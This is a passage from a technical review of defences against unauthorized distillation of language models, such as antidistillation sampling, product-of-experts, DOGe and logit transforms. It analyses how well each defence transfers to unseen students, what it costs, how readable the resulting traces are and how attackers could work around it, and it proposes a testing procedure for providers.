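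Savani and colleagues tested whether the proxy contributes anything, since garbled text might harm any student. They shuffled the scores ADS had computed among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys its information. At equal teacher accuracy, the shuffled version was less effective against the student, so the proxy's scores do contain some information that applies to Llama. They also ran ADS with teacher, proxy and student all from the Qwen family, then all from the Llama family, and describe the results as broadly similar to the mixed case. They don't report how much more the proxy itself would have lost than the student did.

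DOGe's effect also transfers across model families. With a Qwen2.5-3B proxy, Li and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH, and Gemma-3-1b lost 22.7 and 20.4. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper defines the baseline in one place as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the student before any distillation. The paper also has no shuffled control, so part of the loss may be damage that any unusual text would cause.

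Fang and colleagues directly measured the gap between proxy and unseen students. They trained their matrix against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for a Qwen teacher and against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for a Llama teacher, then distilled both the proxies and some unseen models with four algorithms. On GSM8K, the proxies lost 8.79 points on average and the unseen students lost 4.52. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the losses were 6.55 and 5.55. The pattern is less clear when their results are averaged for each student separately.

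| Student | Role | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | proxy | 10.84 | 6.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | unseen | 2.62 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | unseen | 8.45 | 4.35 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | unseen | 3.09 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | proxy | 6.75 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | unseen | 5.12 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | unseen | 3.34 | not tested |

In these results, closeness of architecture to the proxy doesn't predict transfer well. Qwen2.5-3B has the same architecture and size as the Qwen proxy and lacks only its later training to follow instructions. That difference cut the effect to a quarter on GSM8K but didn't change it on MATH-500. The 1.5B model, which is less similar to the proxy, lost three times as much on GSM8K as the 3B model.

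An attacker would compare these results with training the student without a teacher. When Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B only on GSM8K's correct solutions, it scored 68.4%. Adding the defended teacher's logits raised this to between 70.2% and 71.7%, so distillation still helped. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended below its no-teacher score under all four algorithms, as did every unseen student on MATH-500. These students learned from logits, which requires a shared tokenizer, so they all belong to the proxy's family. None is larger than the proxy. The 4.52-point figure therefore applies to closely related students and doesn't estimate the effect on an unrelated student trained on text.

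Allouah and colleagues tested ADS and product-of-experts (PoE), a defence that samples from a weighted blend of the teacher's and the proxy's log-probabilities. For each defence, they changed the proxy from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and kept the teacher and the Llama-3.2-3B student fixed. The student column gives GSM8K results for a passive student, which reached about 57% with no defence.

| Defence | Proxy | Strength | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
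|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 3B | 0.052 | 82.1% | 34% |
| ADS | 1.5B | 0.052 | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| ADS | 1.5B | 0.027 | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| PoE | 3B | 0.65 | 81.6% | 39% |
| PoE | 1.5B | 0.65 | 78.0% | 45.2% |

At unchanged strength, the smaller proxy ruined the teacher's performance along with the student's. The student scored 1.1%, which a provider that looked only at that score would have mistaken for a successful defense. Halving the strength restored the teacher's performance, which suggests that the smaller proxy's scores were about twice as large. The swap harmed PoE less, probably because its strength is a mixing weight between two sets of log-probabilities, so a larger gradient can't increase it.

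After retuning, the 1.5B proxy left the passive student scoring about six points higher than the 3B proxy had. A student that gives more weight to useful traces scored about 52% with either proxy. Allouah and colleagues give no error range for the smaller proxy's runs, so the six-point difference may be partly noise.

### How much transfer to expect

There are decent reasons to expect some transfer. Language models train on overlapping collections of text with nearly the same loss, and a skipped step or a wrong sum is bad training material for all of them. Hartman and colleagues also found that models from different families attend to similar parts of a trace. They scored each sentence by the attention it receives from later sentences, both in the DeepSeek teacher and in a Llama-3.2-3B model that had not yet trained on the teacher's traces. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 on MATH and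 0.67 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and roughly two of the five highest-scoring sentences were the same for both models. This support is indirect, because attention doesn't measure how much a sentence contributes to training, and with an overlap of only two in five, a defence could easily target the wrong sentence.

The main doubt is whether the effect transfers to students much stronger than the proxy. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability $p$, the size of the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose the correct next token has probability 0.30 under the proxy and 0.95 under a strong student. Then $1 - p$ is 0.70 for the proxy and 0.05 for the student, so the proxy overestimates how much withholding that token would hinder the student. The likelihood gap used in PoE has the same weakness, because it identifies what the proxy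 hasn't learned, which a strong student may have learned already.

A strong student may still be vulnerable. If it gives a misleading token probability 0.01, training on that token produces a push of 0.99, which is near the maximum. The inner product on a 3B proxy can't show whether hundreds of such pushes would damage the student's mathematics or only teach it to insert odd words now and then.

The experiments don't settle the question either. In the language-model tests by Savani, Li, Fang, Allouah and their colleagues, the students have at most about three billion parameters and the teachers have seven or eight billion. Commercial providers worry about rival laboratories, whose students may be nearly as capable as the teacher. None of the four papers tests a student much stronger than its proxy or builds an ensemble from several model families. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics,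 so it gives little indication of how well a downstream loss computed on one kind of task works when the student trains for another, such as programming.

The four papers also omit the most direct check, which is to compute the values of one set of answers under both the proxy and the real student and report how well they agree. This check would take little compute. Each model can split the text with its own tokenizer and add up its own token values, so whole answers are comparable even where single tokens aren't.

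### A procedure for choosing and checking

A provider can do much of the missing work itself, since open models are available to play the unseen student.

1. List the models an attacker might plausibly start from and group them by family. Put whole families aside, including at least one model clearly stronger than the proxy. Holding out only a different size from the proxy's own family is too easy a test. Use none of the held-out models to choose the proxy, the downstream loss or the strength.
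2. Choose $\varepsilon$ on the actual proxy by comparing the estimate with the exact derivative. Then compute the values of a few thousand undefended answers under the proxy and under each held-out model, and correlate the rankings. If the correlation is near zero, change the proxy before spending money on student training.
3. Set the strength by its effect on the teacher. Decide how much accuracy the teacher may lose on each benchmark, and adjust $\lambda$ until it loses that much. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another proxy, dataset or paper means very little.
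4. Train the proxy, one of its relatives and the held-out models on the defended answers, on undefended answers and on answers from the shuffled control at equal teacher accuracy. With five students and three repeats this makes 45 training runs, which is affordable with low-rank adaptation on small models, less so for the strong one.
5. For each unseen student, divide its loss from the defence by the proxy's loss. The averages of Fang and colleagues give 0.51 on GSM8K and 0.85 on MATH-500, but for their least affected student the ratios are 0.24 and 0.66. The attacker chooses the student, so the lowest ratio should count for more than the average. Check too whether that student still ends above its undistilled baseline.
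6. Go back to step 2 after every change of proxy, including a new version of the same model, and after every change of teacher or held-out data. If a disappointing result on a held-out family leads to a redesign, that family has become part of the design, and the next test needs a fresh one.

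## Changing the teacher's token choices during generation

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the teacher picks each token. The teacher computes its usual probabilities, the proxy student provides a score for every candidate token, and the software draws the next token from a combination of the two. ADS does not change the teacher's weights, so a provider can adjust the strength of the defence, or switch it off, for each request.

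### From penalty to sampling rule

The score is the amount by which the proxy's downstream loss would rise after one training step on the candidate token $y$, which is the training value with its sign reversed. Savani and colleagues write it as $\Delta(y \mid x_{1:t})$ and call it a penalty because it penalises text that is good for distillation. In effect, it is a bonus for tokens that would raise the proxy's loss, since the defence makes a token more likely when its score is higher.

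Computing the penalty directly from this definition is infeasible. For each candidate token, the provider would have to compute a gradient, update the proxy and run it over the whole held-out dataset. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the 2,246 held-out GSM8K problems that Allouah and colleagues used, a single 500-token trace would need 50 million gradients and about 112 billion passes over held-out answers.

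The finite-difference estimate avoids nearly all of this work. The provider computes the gradient $g$ of the downstream loss once, before it serves any requests. Each token then needs one pass through each of the two shifted copies of the proxy, for a total of 1,000 passes for the same trace. $\widehat{\Delta}(y \mid x_{1:t})$ denotes this estimate of the penalty.

The copy at $\theta_P + \varepsilon g$ is a slightly worse student than the proxy, and the copy at $\theta_P - \varepsilon g$ is slightly better. A token gets a positive penalty if the worse student assigns it a higher probability than the better student does. ADS therefore pushes the teacher towards text that a worse student would generate.

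Savani and colleagues changed this estimate between versions. In April 2025, they compared the worse copy with the unshifted proxy, using a step of 0.0001. In the later version, they compared the worse copy with the better one, using a step of 0.01. Both methods need two passes, but the error of the two-sided estimate shrinks with the square of the step, so it stays accurate with a larger step, which reduces rounding error. They also tried computing the derivative exactly, which gave similar results but ruled out a fast attention routine and slowed sampling about eightfold.

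The last step adds the penalty to the teacher's log-probabilities:

$$p_{\text{ADS}}(y \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p(y \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda\, \widehat{\Delta}(y \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

$\theta_T$ is the teacher's parameters, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary sampling.

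Suppose the teacher has finished one step of a calculation and can start the next with "So", "Next" or "Wait". It gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their penalties are −1, 0.5 and 2. At strength 0.5 and temperature 1, the software multiplies the probabilities by $e^{-0.5}$, $e^{0.25}$ and $e^{1}$, which gives 0.364, 0.385 and 0.272. Dividing by their sum, 1.021, gives new probabilities of about 0.36, 0.38 and 0.27. A higher strength would change the probabilities more.

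| Strength | "So" | "Next" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

None of these words is a mistake, so the teacher can still solve the problem. If the candidates were instead one correct product and two incorrect ones, the same shift at strength 0.5 would make the teacher pick an incorrect one nearly two-thirds of the time.

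The temperature divides only the teacher's part of the sum, so lowering it weakens the penalty. At 0.6, the setting Savani and colleagues used, the probabilities in the example become about 53%, 35% and 12%. They found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made little difference to the defence, plausibly because changing the penalty's strength can compensate.

The teacher's own probabilities keep most nonsense out of the text, but the penalty has no upper limit, so it can make a normally irrelevant word likely. If a word has probability 0.000001, and $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is 13 for that word and near zero for the rest, its weight rises by a factor of about 440,000 and its probability to about 30%. With more than 100,000 candidates at every position, a few such outliers are enough to put strange words into an otherwise sensible trace.

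### The first results

Savani and colleagues published their first results, on GSM8K and MATH, in April 2025. They presented a more complete version at the NeurIPS conference later that year, adding the multiple-choice test MMLU. For each of many strengths, they generated a training set with the DeepSeek teacher and the Qwen proxy, trained the Llama student on it, and plotted the student's accuracy against the teacher's.

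The main comparison was with raising the temperature. Any disturbance to the teacher's token choices makes its text worse, and a student may learn less from worse text. A defence therefore has to harm the student more than raising the temperature does for the same loss of teacher accuracy. ADS did this on all three benchmarks, by very different margins.

On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student scored up to 52%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's score by 4% left the student at about 52%. ADS lowered the teacher's score by the same amount but reduced the student's to 40%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

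On GSM8K, the most favourable result for a provider came at a mild setting, where the student lost nine points of accuracy and the teacher lost one. To push the student below its undistilled baseline, ADS had to lower the teacher's accuracy to about 70%. Raising the temperature did the same only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. These figures come from smoothed curves fitted to many runs, so a one-point change in the teacher's accuracy is less certain than it looks.

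The defense probably worked least well on MATH. Slides by Savani and colleagues show the student's score falling by roughly 10, 20 and 3 points on the three benchmarks when the teacher's falls by 5, and they describe the task with the smallest drop as hard. A defense can't lower a student's score much if the student learns little from the undefended teacher.

These losses depend on which tokens the defence favours. The control with shuffled penalties harmed students less at equal teacher accuracy, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the losses.

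However, teacher accuracy understates what customers lose. In these tests, after a trace ended, the software added the start of a final answer and let the model complete it in up to 32 more tokens, so a trace full of nonsense could still count as a success. In one published example, at a strength that left the teacher with 82.0% accuracy, a sound solution to a question about saving for a wallet ends with the stray word "beverage" and a reference to "Stingy Betty". In another, at 70.8% teacher accuracy, the trace starts with the word "fiber" repeated and a refusal to help with "painting charges", then solves the problem correctly. At 28.4%, the trace is mostly fragments in English and Chinese, but the final answer is still right.

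In an April 2025 talk, Kolter called Savani and colleagues' defence "not a practical approach yet by any means". He objected to the extra passes and the loss of teacher accuracy, and expected that an attacker could get around the defence with filters. He reported that when the teacher's accuracy was about 80%, the student's fell from 62% to about 45%.

Later groups have used ADS as a baseline at very different strengths. The wallet example used $\lambda = 0.0025$, while Allouah and colleagues needed 0.052 to bring the same teacher to 82.1% on GSM8K with the same proxy, probably because the two implementations scale the gradient differently. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports its best results at 0.0868, with a finite-difference step of 0.001. Javaheri and colleagues, with a smaller teacher, treated 0.0316 as low strength and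 0.18 as high. Readers can compare these experiments only by the teacher's accuracy at each setting.

### Deriving Product-of-Experts

In May 2026, Allouah and colleagues arrived at the ADS rule from a more general question. A provider wants to release outputs with the lowest possible average training value, and may move only a limited KL divergence away from the original teacher. For one prompt, write $\pi_T$ for the teacher's probabilities over possible outputs, $\pi$ for the released ones and $v$ for the training value. With the limit turned into a price of $1/\lambda$ per unit of divergence, the provider minimises

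$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,v(y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't lower the total, so the derivative is the same constant $c$ for every output:

$$v(y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_T(y)\, e^{-\lambda v(y)}$$

The provider multiplies each output's probability by a factor that shrinks as the output's training value grows, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger $\lambda$ makes the factor shrink faster, and a looser limit on divergence from the original distribution allows a larger $\lambda$. Any measure of training value can be used in this rule to give a defence, and ADS uses the gradient measure.

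Product-of-Experts (PoE) comes from a measure that needs no gradient. It takes an output's value to be the teacher's likelihood advantage over the proxy, $v(y) = \log \pi_T(y) - \log \pi_P(y)$. Substituting this into the rule gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_T(y)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_P(y)^{\lambda}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Allouah and colleagues write the weight as $\gamma$ to distinguish it from the strength of ADS.

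In the three-word example, the teacher gives the words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a proxy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights at $\gamma = 0.5$ are the square roots of the products, which are $\sqrt{0.12} = 0.346$, $\sqrt{0.15} = 0.387$ and $\sqrt{0.03} = 0.173$. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. "So" falls from first place to second because the teacher gives it three times the probability that the proxy does.

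If the teacher and the proxy both assign a word a very low probability, the word stays improbable under PoE, whatever the weight, but ADS can raise its probability.

The derivation applies to complete answers, but both defences choose one token at a time because no provider can list all possible answers. Choosing this way can miss penalties that come later in the trace. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to begin a trace in two ways, neither of which has any immediate penalty. One beginning always leads to a token with penalty 2 and the other to a token with penalty −2. At strength 0.5, the rule for complete answers would choose the harmful path (penalty 2) 88% of the time, but the token-by-token version of ADS chooses it 50% of the time. Hartman and colleagues call ADS greedy for a related reason. It handles each output separately, although the student trains on the whole collection.

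The rule also assumes a passive student, which trains on everything it receives. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal defence exists against a student that gives more weight to useful outputs, but PoE isn't derived from that defence. In their tests of both defences, such a student recovered much of what the passive student had lost.

A harder problem for PoE is that the teacher's advantage over the proxy is also what customers pay for. The chosen proxy weights were 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH, so the proxy counted for more than the teacher. At a weight of 1, customers would get only the proxy's answers. These weights reduce accuracy only slightly on school mathematics, because a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model can solve most of the problems. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, one reached 68.4% on GSM8K without any teacher. The same weights would probably reduce the teacher's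 accuracy far more on tasks that the proxy can't do at all.

### Running cost and readable traces

Allouah and colleagues compared the defences with the same three models that Savani and colleagues used. The losses below are relative to the undefended teacher and a passive student trained on its answers.

| Benchmark | Defence | Points the teacher lost | Points the passive student lost | Generation time |
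|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ADS | 5.1 | 23 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 5.6 | 18 | 1.64× |
| MATH | ADS | 0.6 | 6.2 | 3.85× |
| MATH | PoE | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.33× |

ADS protects better against this student on GSM8K, and on MATH it lowers the student's accuracy by the same amount with a smaller loss of teacher accuracy. A Llama student trained on only questions and final answers scored 3.4% on GSM8K and 11.3% on MATH. When trained on defended traces, the student scored 34% or 39% on GSM8K, so the traces still helped far more than final answers alone. On MATH it scored about 9%, so an attacker would have done better to train on only the questions and final answers.

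PoE is faster than ADS because it runs the proxy once per token instead of twice. It also keeps only one copy of the proxy in memory, while ADS keeps two. At 16 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter proxy takes up about 6 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the teacher.

The measured slowdown is larger than expected from the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with two 3-billion-parameter proxy passes does about 1.9 times the work of the teacher alone, and with one pass about 1.4 times. Serving software adds delays for each model it runs, so a provider should measure the time on its own system. If the figures in the table are times per answer, PoE's time is also lower because its traces are shorter.

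*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* avoids the proxy passes. Training builds the shift into the teacher's logits before any customer sends a request, so the paper calls its method a training-time analogue of ADS.

PoE also produces more readable traces. In scoring by Allouah and colleagues' judge model, PoE had more high-scoring traces than ADS on both benchmarks and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. One problem is to find how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three quarters of them. The PoE trace reaches the answer, 24, in four numbered steps. The ADS trace repeats the word "raid", restates the question and contains no calculation. Other ADS traces are correct and readable, though longer and more mechanical.

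A readable PoE trace can still leave out reasoning steps. In a question about how many countries four people have visited, the PoE trace restates the relations between them and then gives all the remaining numbers at once, without showing the multiplications. The undefended teacher works through each one and checks it. The proxy is not a reasoning model, so blending in its probabilities probably pulls the teacher towards a shorter style. Some of PoE's protection may therefore come from missing steps, and any method of shortening traces could provide that part of the protection too. Comparing PoE with undefended traces cut to the same length could settle this.

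### When the interface returns class probabilities

Some interfaces return no text. An image classifier, for instance, returns a probability for each class, and most customers read only the top one. An attacker without labelled images can send unlabelled ones and train a student to match the returned probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh applied ADS to this case in July 2026.

A student trained on text sees only one sampled token at each position, so it needs many draws to learn about the altered probabilities, while a student of a classifier sees them all exactly on every request. ADS should therefore be more effective against a student of a classifier, but Ullah and Khojasteh found that it harmed the teacher more than the student.

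The defence did little at low strength, largely because the teacher was overconfident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the teacher's typical top probability was above 0.99999. The other nine classes shared less than a millionth, so a low-strength defence had almost nothing to alter. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the defence had no measurable effect on teacher or student below a strength of about 0.12.

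At higher strengths, the defence starts to change the top label, first on images where the top two classes are close. Moving their probabilities from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% gives the customer a different label but barely changes what the student learns. At strength 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the defence changed 26.1% of the labels. These changes accounted for all of the teacher's 12.2-point drop in accuracy, but only 3.1 points of the student's 5.9-point drop.

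The remedy, ADS-C, limits the strength separately for each image so that the top label never changes. If $t$ is the top class and $j$ is any rival on which the penalty is higher, the limit is

$$\lambda(x) = \min_j \frac{\log p_t - \log p_j - m}{\widehat{\Delta}_j - \widehat{\Delta}_t}$$

The numerator is the top class's lead over the rival, minus a small reserve $m$, and the denominator is how fast the penalty reduces that lead. If the limit is higher than the requested strength, the requested strength applies. If the limit is negative, the image gets no penalty.

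The three-word example also applies here, with classes in place of words. At strength 0.5, ADS put the second candidate ahead of the first. With a reserve of 0.05, the limit on strength is $(\log 2 - 0.05)/1.5 = 0.43$ for the second candidate and $(\log 6 - 0.05)/3 = 0.58$ for the third. ADS-C uses the smaller limit and returns probabilities of about 39%, 37% and 24%, so the first candidate remains the most likely.

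The top label never changes, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same. The table gives student accuracy at a requested strength of 3. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | Undefended probabilities | Probabilities under ADS-C | Top labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

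Plain ADS would have had to lower the teacher's score by 22 to 33 points to harm these students as much. But an attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the top labels alone, which the defence does not change, so this student loses nothing. Ullah and Khojasteh correctly argue that the defence reverses the incentive to copy probabilities, but on the two CIFAR datasets the probabilities were no more useful than the labels even without the defence. An attacker that picks the better option therefore gets almost exactly as good a student as it would have without the defence.

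ADS-C would be more useful where the probabilities carry extra information. When the CIFAR-100 teacher returned probabilities flattened by a temperature of 4, the undefended student gained 4.7 points. A defence that forces the attacker back to top labels would remove a real advantage there, but it would also harm customers who use the probabilities, for example to estimate risk.

To harm a student that uses only labels, the defender must give some customers wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried this by lifting the limit for a random tenth of the CIFAR-100 images. The teacher's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the label-only student's fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. When they lifted the limit for half of the images or more, the student lost fewer points than the teacher.

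Their tests provide little evidence about unknown students, because the proxy always had the same architecture as the student. They do clarify that if a provider returns token probabilities alongside its text, distorting only the probabilities would not hinder a student trained on the text alone.

### Changing the random draws

A provider can also leave the token probabilities unchanged and control the random numbers used to select tokens. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this defence, called LADS, against attackers who spread their requests over many accounts. LADS does not need a proxy student.

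Normally each request gets fresh random numbers. LADS derives them from the meaning of the prompt and from how many similar prompts the account has already sent. Successive requests from one account get different random numbers, so a customer with a single account sees the same variety and quality as without LADS. But when two accounts send similar prompts for the first time, they get the same random numbers, so their answers tend to be similar.

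In the simplest case, where there is no prompt, 50 accounts that each collect 100 samples end up with 100 different samples instead of 5,000. Diao and colleagues show that the bound on the gap between a student's training loss and its loss on new data then shrinks with the square root of the number of requests per account instead of the total number of requests. For 50 accounts, that makes the bound about seven times as large. With real prompts, the effect depends on how similar the prompts are. In tests with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and students of seven or eight billion parameters, the researchers report lower student accuracy in mathematics and programming.

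An attacker can avoid the duplication by sending each kind of question from only one account. That account then has to send more requests, which makes it easier to notice.

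## Fine-tuning the teacher and weighing the cost

ADS and product-of-experts run a proxy student for every token the teacher generates. A provider can instead use the proxy only during a training run that builds the distortion into the teacher, then serve the altered model like any other. Most of the extra computation is then done once per model and doesn't grow with the number of answers.

### The nasty teacher

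This approach began in image classification. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained a "nasty teacher", a classifier that picks the right class but returns misleading probabilities for the others. They froze an ordinary classifier $A$ and trained a second network $T$ of the same design to minimise

$$\text{CE}(p_T, y) - \omega \tau^2\, \text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_A)$$

The cross-entropy term CE is the usual loss on the correct label $y$ and keeps the classifier accurate. The KL term, weighted by $\omega$, rewards distance from the ordinary classifier's probabilities after a temperature $\tau$ has flattened both sets of probabilities. The trained network gives high scores to a few unrelated classes, such as "dog" for a picture of a bird. The method needs no proxy student.

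On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 scored 77.42%, and the ordinary one scored 77.44%. The students below trained on the true labels, either alone or together with a teacher's probabilities.

| Student | Labels only | With the ordinary teacher | With the nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 79.0% | 74.8% |

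MobileNetV2 learned almost nothing, but ResNet-18 scored only 2.6 points lower than when it was trained on labels alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker students rely more on the teacher's guidance.

The main objection is that the distortion is the same in every answer because the weights are fixed, so an attacker with enough input-output pairs can learn its pattern and correct all the stored answers. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, found that simple transformations of the nasty teacher's outputs recover much of what they hide. The provider would need another training run to change the distortion, and that wouldn't protect answers the attacker already has. Sampled text reveals less of the distortion than full probabilities do, so the correction should be harder to learn from a language model's answers.

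Ma and colleagues also noticed that the features entering the last layer looked much the same in both classifiers. Training had mainly changed the last layer, the only part DOGe retrains in a language model.

### DOGe

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state $h$, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. DOGe, published in May 2025, trains only $W$. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 4,000 numbers in the hidden state, $W$ has 600 million entries, less than a tenth of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model.

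The loss resembles the nasty teacher's, with a proxy student's probabilities $p_P$ in place of the ordinary classifier's:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \sum_t m_t\, \text{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) \,\|\, p_P(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, computed on answers that the teacher wrote before the defence. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so the divergence term pushes only the reasoning away from the proxy. Li and colleagues find the boundary from the model's own markers or from phrases such as "The answer is:". The mask can't fully protect the final answer, because the same $W$ produces every token, so the fine-tuning loss has to keep the answer correct. Li and colleagues print a plus sign before $\lambda$, but they describe maximising the divergence, which requires a minus.

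The divergence has no upper limit, and the easiest way to raise it is often to make a strange word slightly more likely. Take the earlier example of "So", "Next" and "Wait", with teacher probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.40. If the teacher moves one percentage point of probability from "Next" to a word that the proxy gives a probability of one in a million, it rises to 0.48. This probably explains the mixed languages and stray words in DOGe's worst traces.

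Li and colleagues trained for 100 updates of 128 examples each, so they went through GSM8K's 7,473 training problems less than twice. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points, for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B teacher with a Qwen2.5-3B proxy. ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
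| Defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1b student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

A Qwen3-8B teacher gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, while its students lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points. The teachers' gains in mathematics may come simply from the fine-tuning half of the loss, which trains on mathematics problems.

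Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reports several runs of DOGe, using its official code and a Llama-3.2-3B student. With ordinary sampling, the teacher scored 89.4% on GSM8K and the student 57.5%. In some DOGe runs, the teacher's accuracy collapsed to about 31%. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83–87% and the student 55–57%, so DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy more than the student's. This student is three times the size of those Li and colleagues used, which may partly explain the less favourable results.

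Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied DOGe to Gemma-3-12B, with Gemma-3-1b as the proxy. At the strongest setting before the output collapsed, a student trained on the unfiltered answers still reached 91% on GSM8K. The answers degenerated only towards the end, so the student could learn from the sound text before that.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good strength $\lambda$ takes an extensive search. They found modest protection at 0.00001 and a good compromise at 0.00003, but at 0.0001 the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to nearly zero.

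Li and colleagues' evidence on readability is also weak. A judge model rated between 19% and 31% of the traces as unnatural, depending on the dataset. They describe this as a sign that most changes go unnoticed, but a customer would notice a fault in every fourth answer. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of traces out of 30, the stated sample per dataset, so they can't have come from that sample. The case for broader training data is also uncertain, because the main text reports that training on Tulu weakened students more than training on GSM8K did, while an appendix reports the opposite.

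### Transforming the logits

Fang and colleagues designed their defence, published in February 2026, for an interface that returns logits. They start from the fact that logits contain more information than the next token alone. After both "9 × 12 =" and "Half of 216 is", the next token should be "108", but the teacher's other likely tokens differ. "96" is a plausible mistake in the multiplication, and "106" is a plausible mistake in the halving.

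Conditional mutual information measures the extra content:

$$I(X; Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y)$$

$X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the correct next token and $Z$ is the teacher's logits. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. If the two texts above are equally likely, someone who knows only that the next token is "108" has one bit of uncertainty about which text came before it. The conditional mutual information is one bit if the logits identify the text, since no uncertainty then remains, and zero if the interface returns only the token.

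To reduce this quantity, Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a trained matrix. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries. They instead use $E + AB$, where $E$ leaves the logits unchanged and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank 32. This requires training 9.6 million numbers, about 0.1% of the teacher's size.

The information is infeasible to compute for long texts, so the training minimises two substitutes. One is the ordinary loss on the correct token, without which the teacher's accuracy fell drastically. The other is the cosine between the proxy's gradients under the altered and original logits. To save computation, Fang and colleagues use only the gradient of the proxy's second-to-last layer. The cosine started at 1 and settled at about −0.2, an angle of 102 degrees, so a student that follows the altered logits moves slightly against the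 direction set by the original ones. They acknowledge having no proof that turning the gradient reduces the information.

The theorem that a matrix can't increase the conditional mutual information is correct, but it doesn't show that the matrix reduces it. If the matrix has an inverse, the original logits can be computed from the altered ones, so the information stays the same. A matrix of the form $E + AB$ almost always has an inverse. The defence therefore misdirects the student's training without removing information from the logits, and the objection to the nasty teacher's fixed distortion applies here too.

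The defence lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher from 53.8% to 50.4% on MATH-500. The students below trained with the standard KL loss, and none of them was the proxy.

| Student | Correct solutions only | With the original logits | With the altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |

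The altered logits hurt the students more than the original ones helped, so an attacker would do better to discard the logits and keep the solutions. The original logits added at most 2.6 points, so there was little to protect. On MMLU, the unseen students lost about two points on average. Fang and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to MMLU's short answers, since disturbances build up over a long derivation.

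This attack also requires an unusually open interface. The students train on correct solutions from the dataset, so the teacher must return a full set of logits for every token of text the caller supplies.

### Conflict-aware logit adapters

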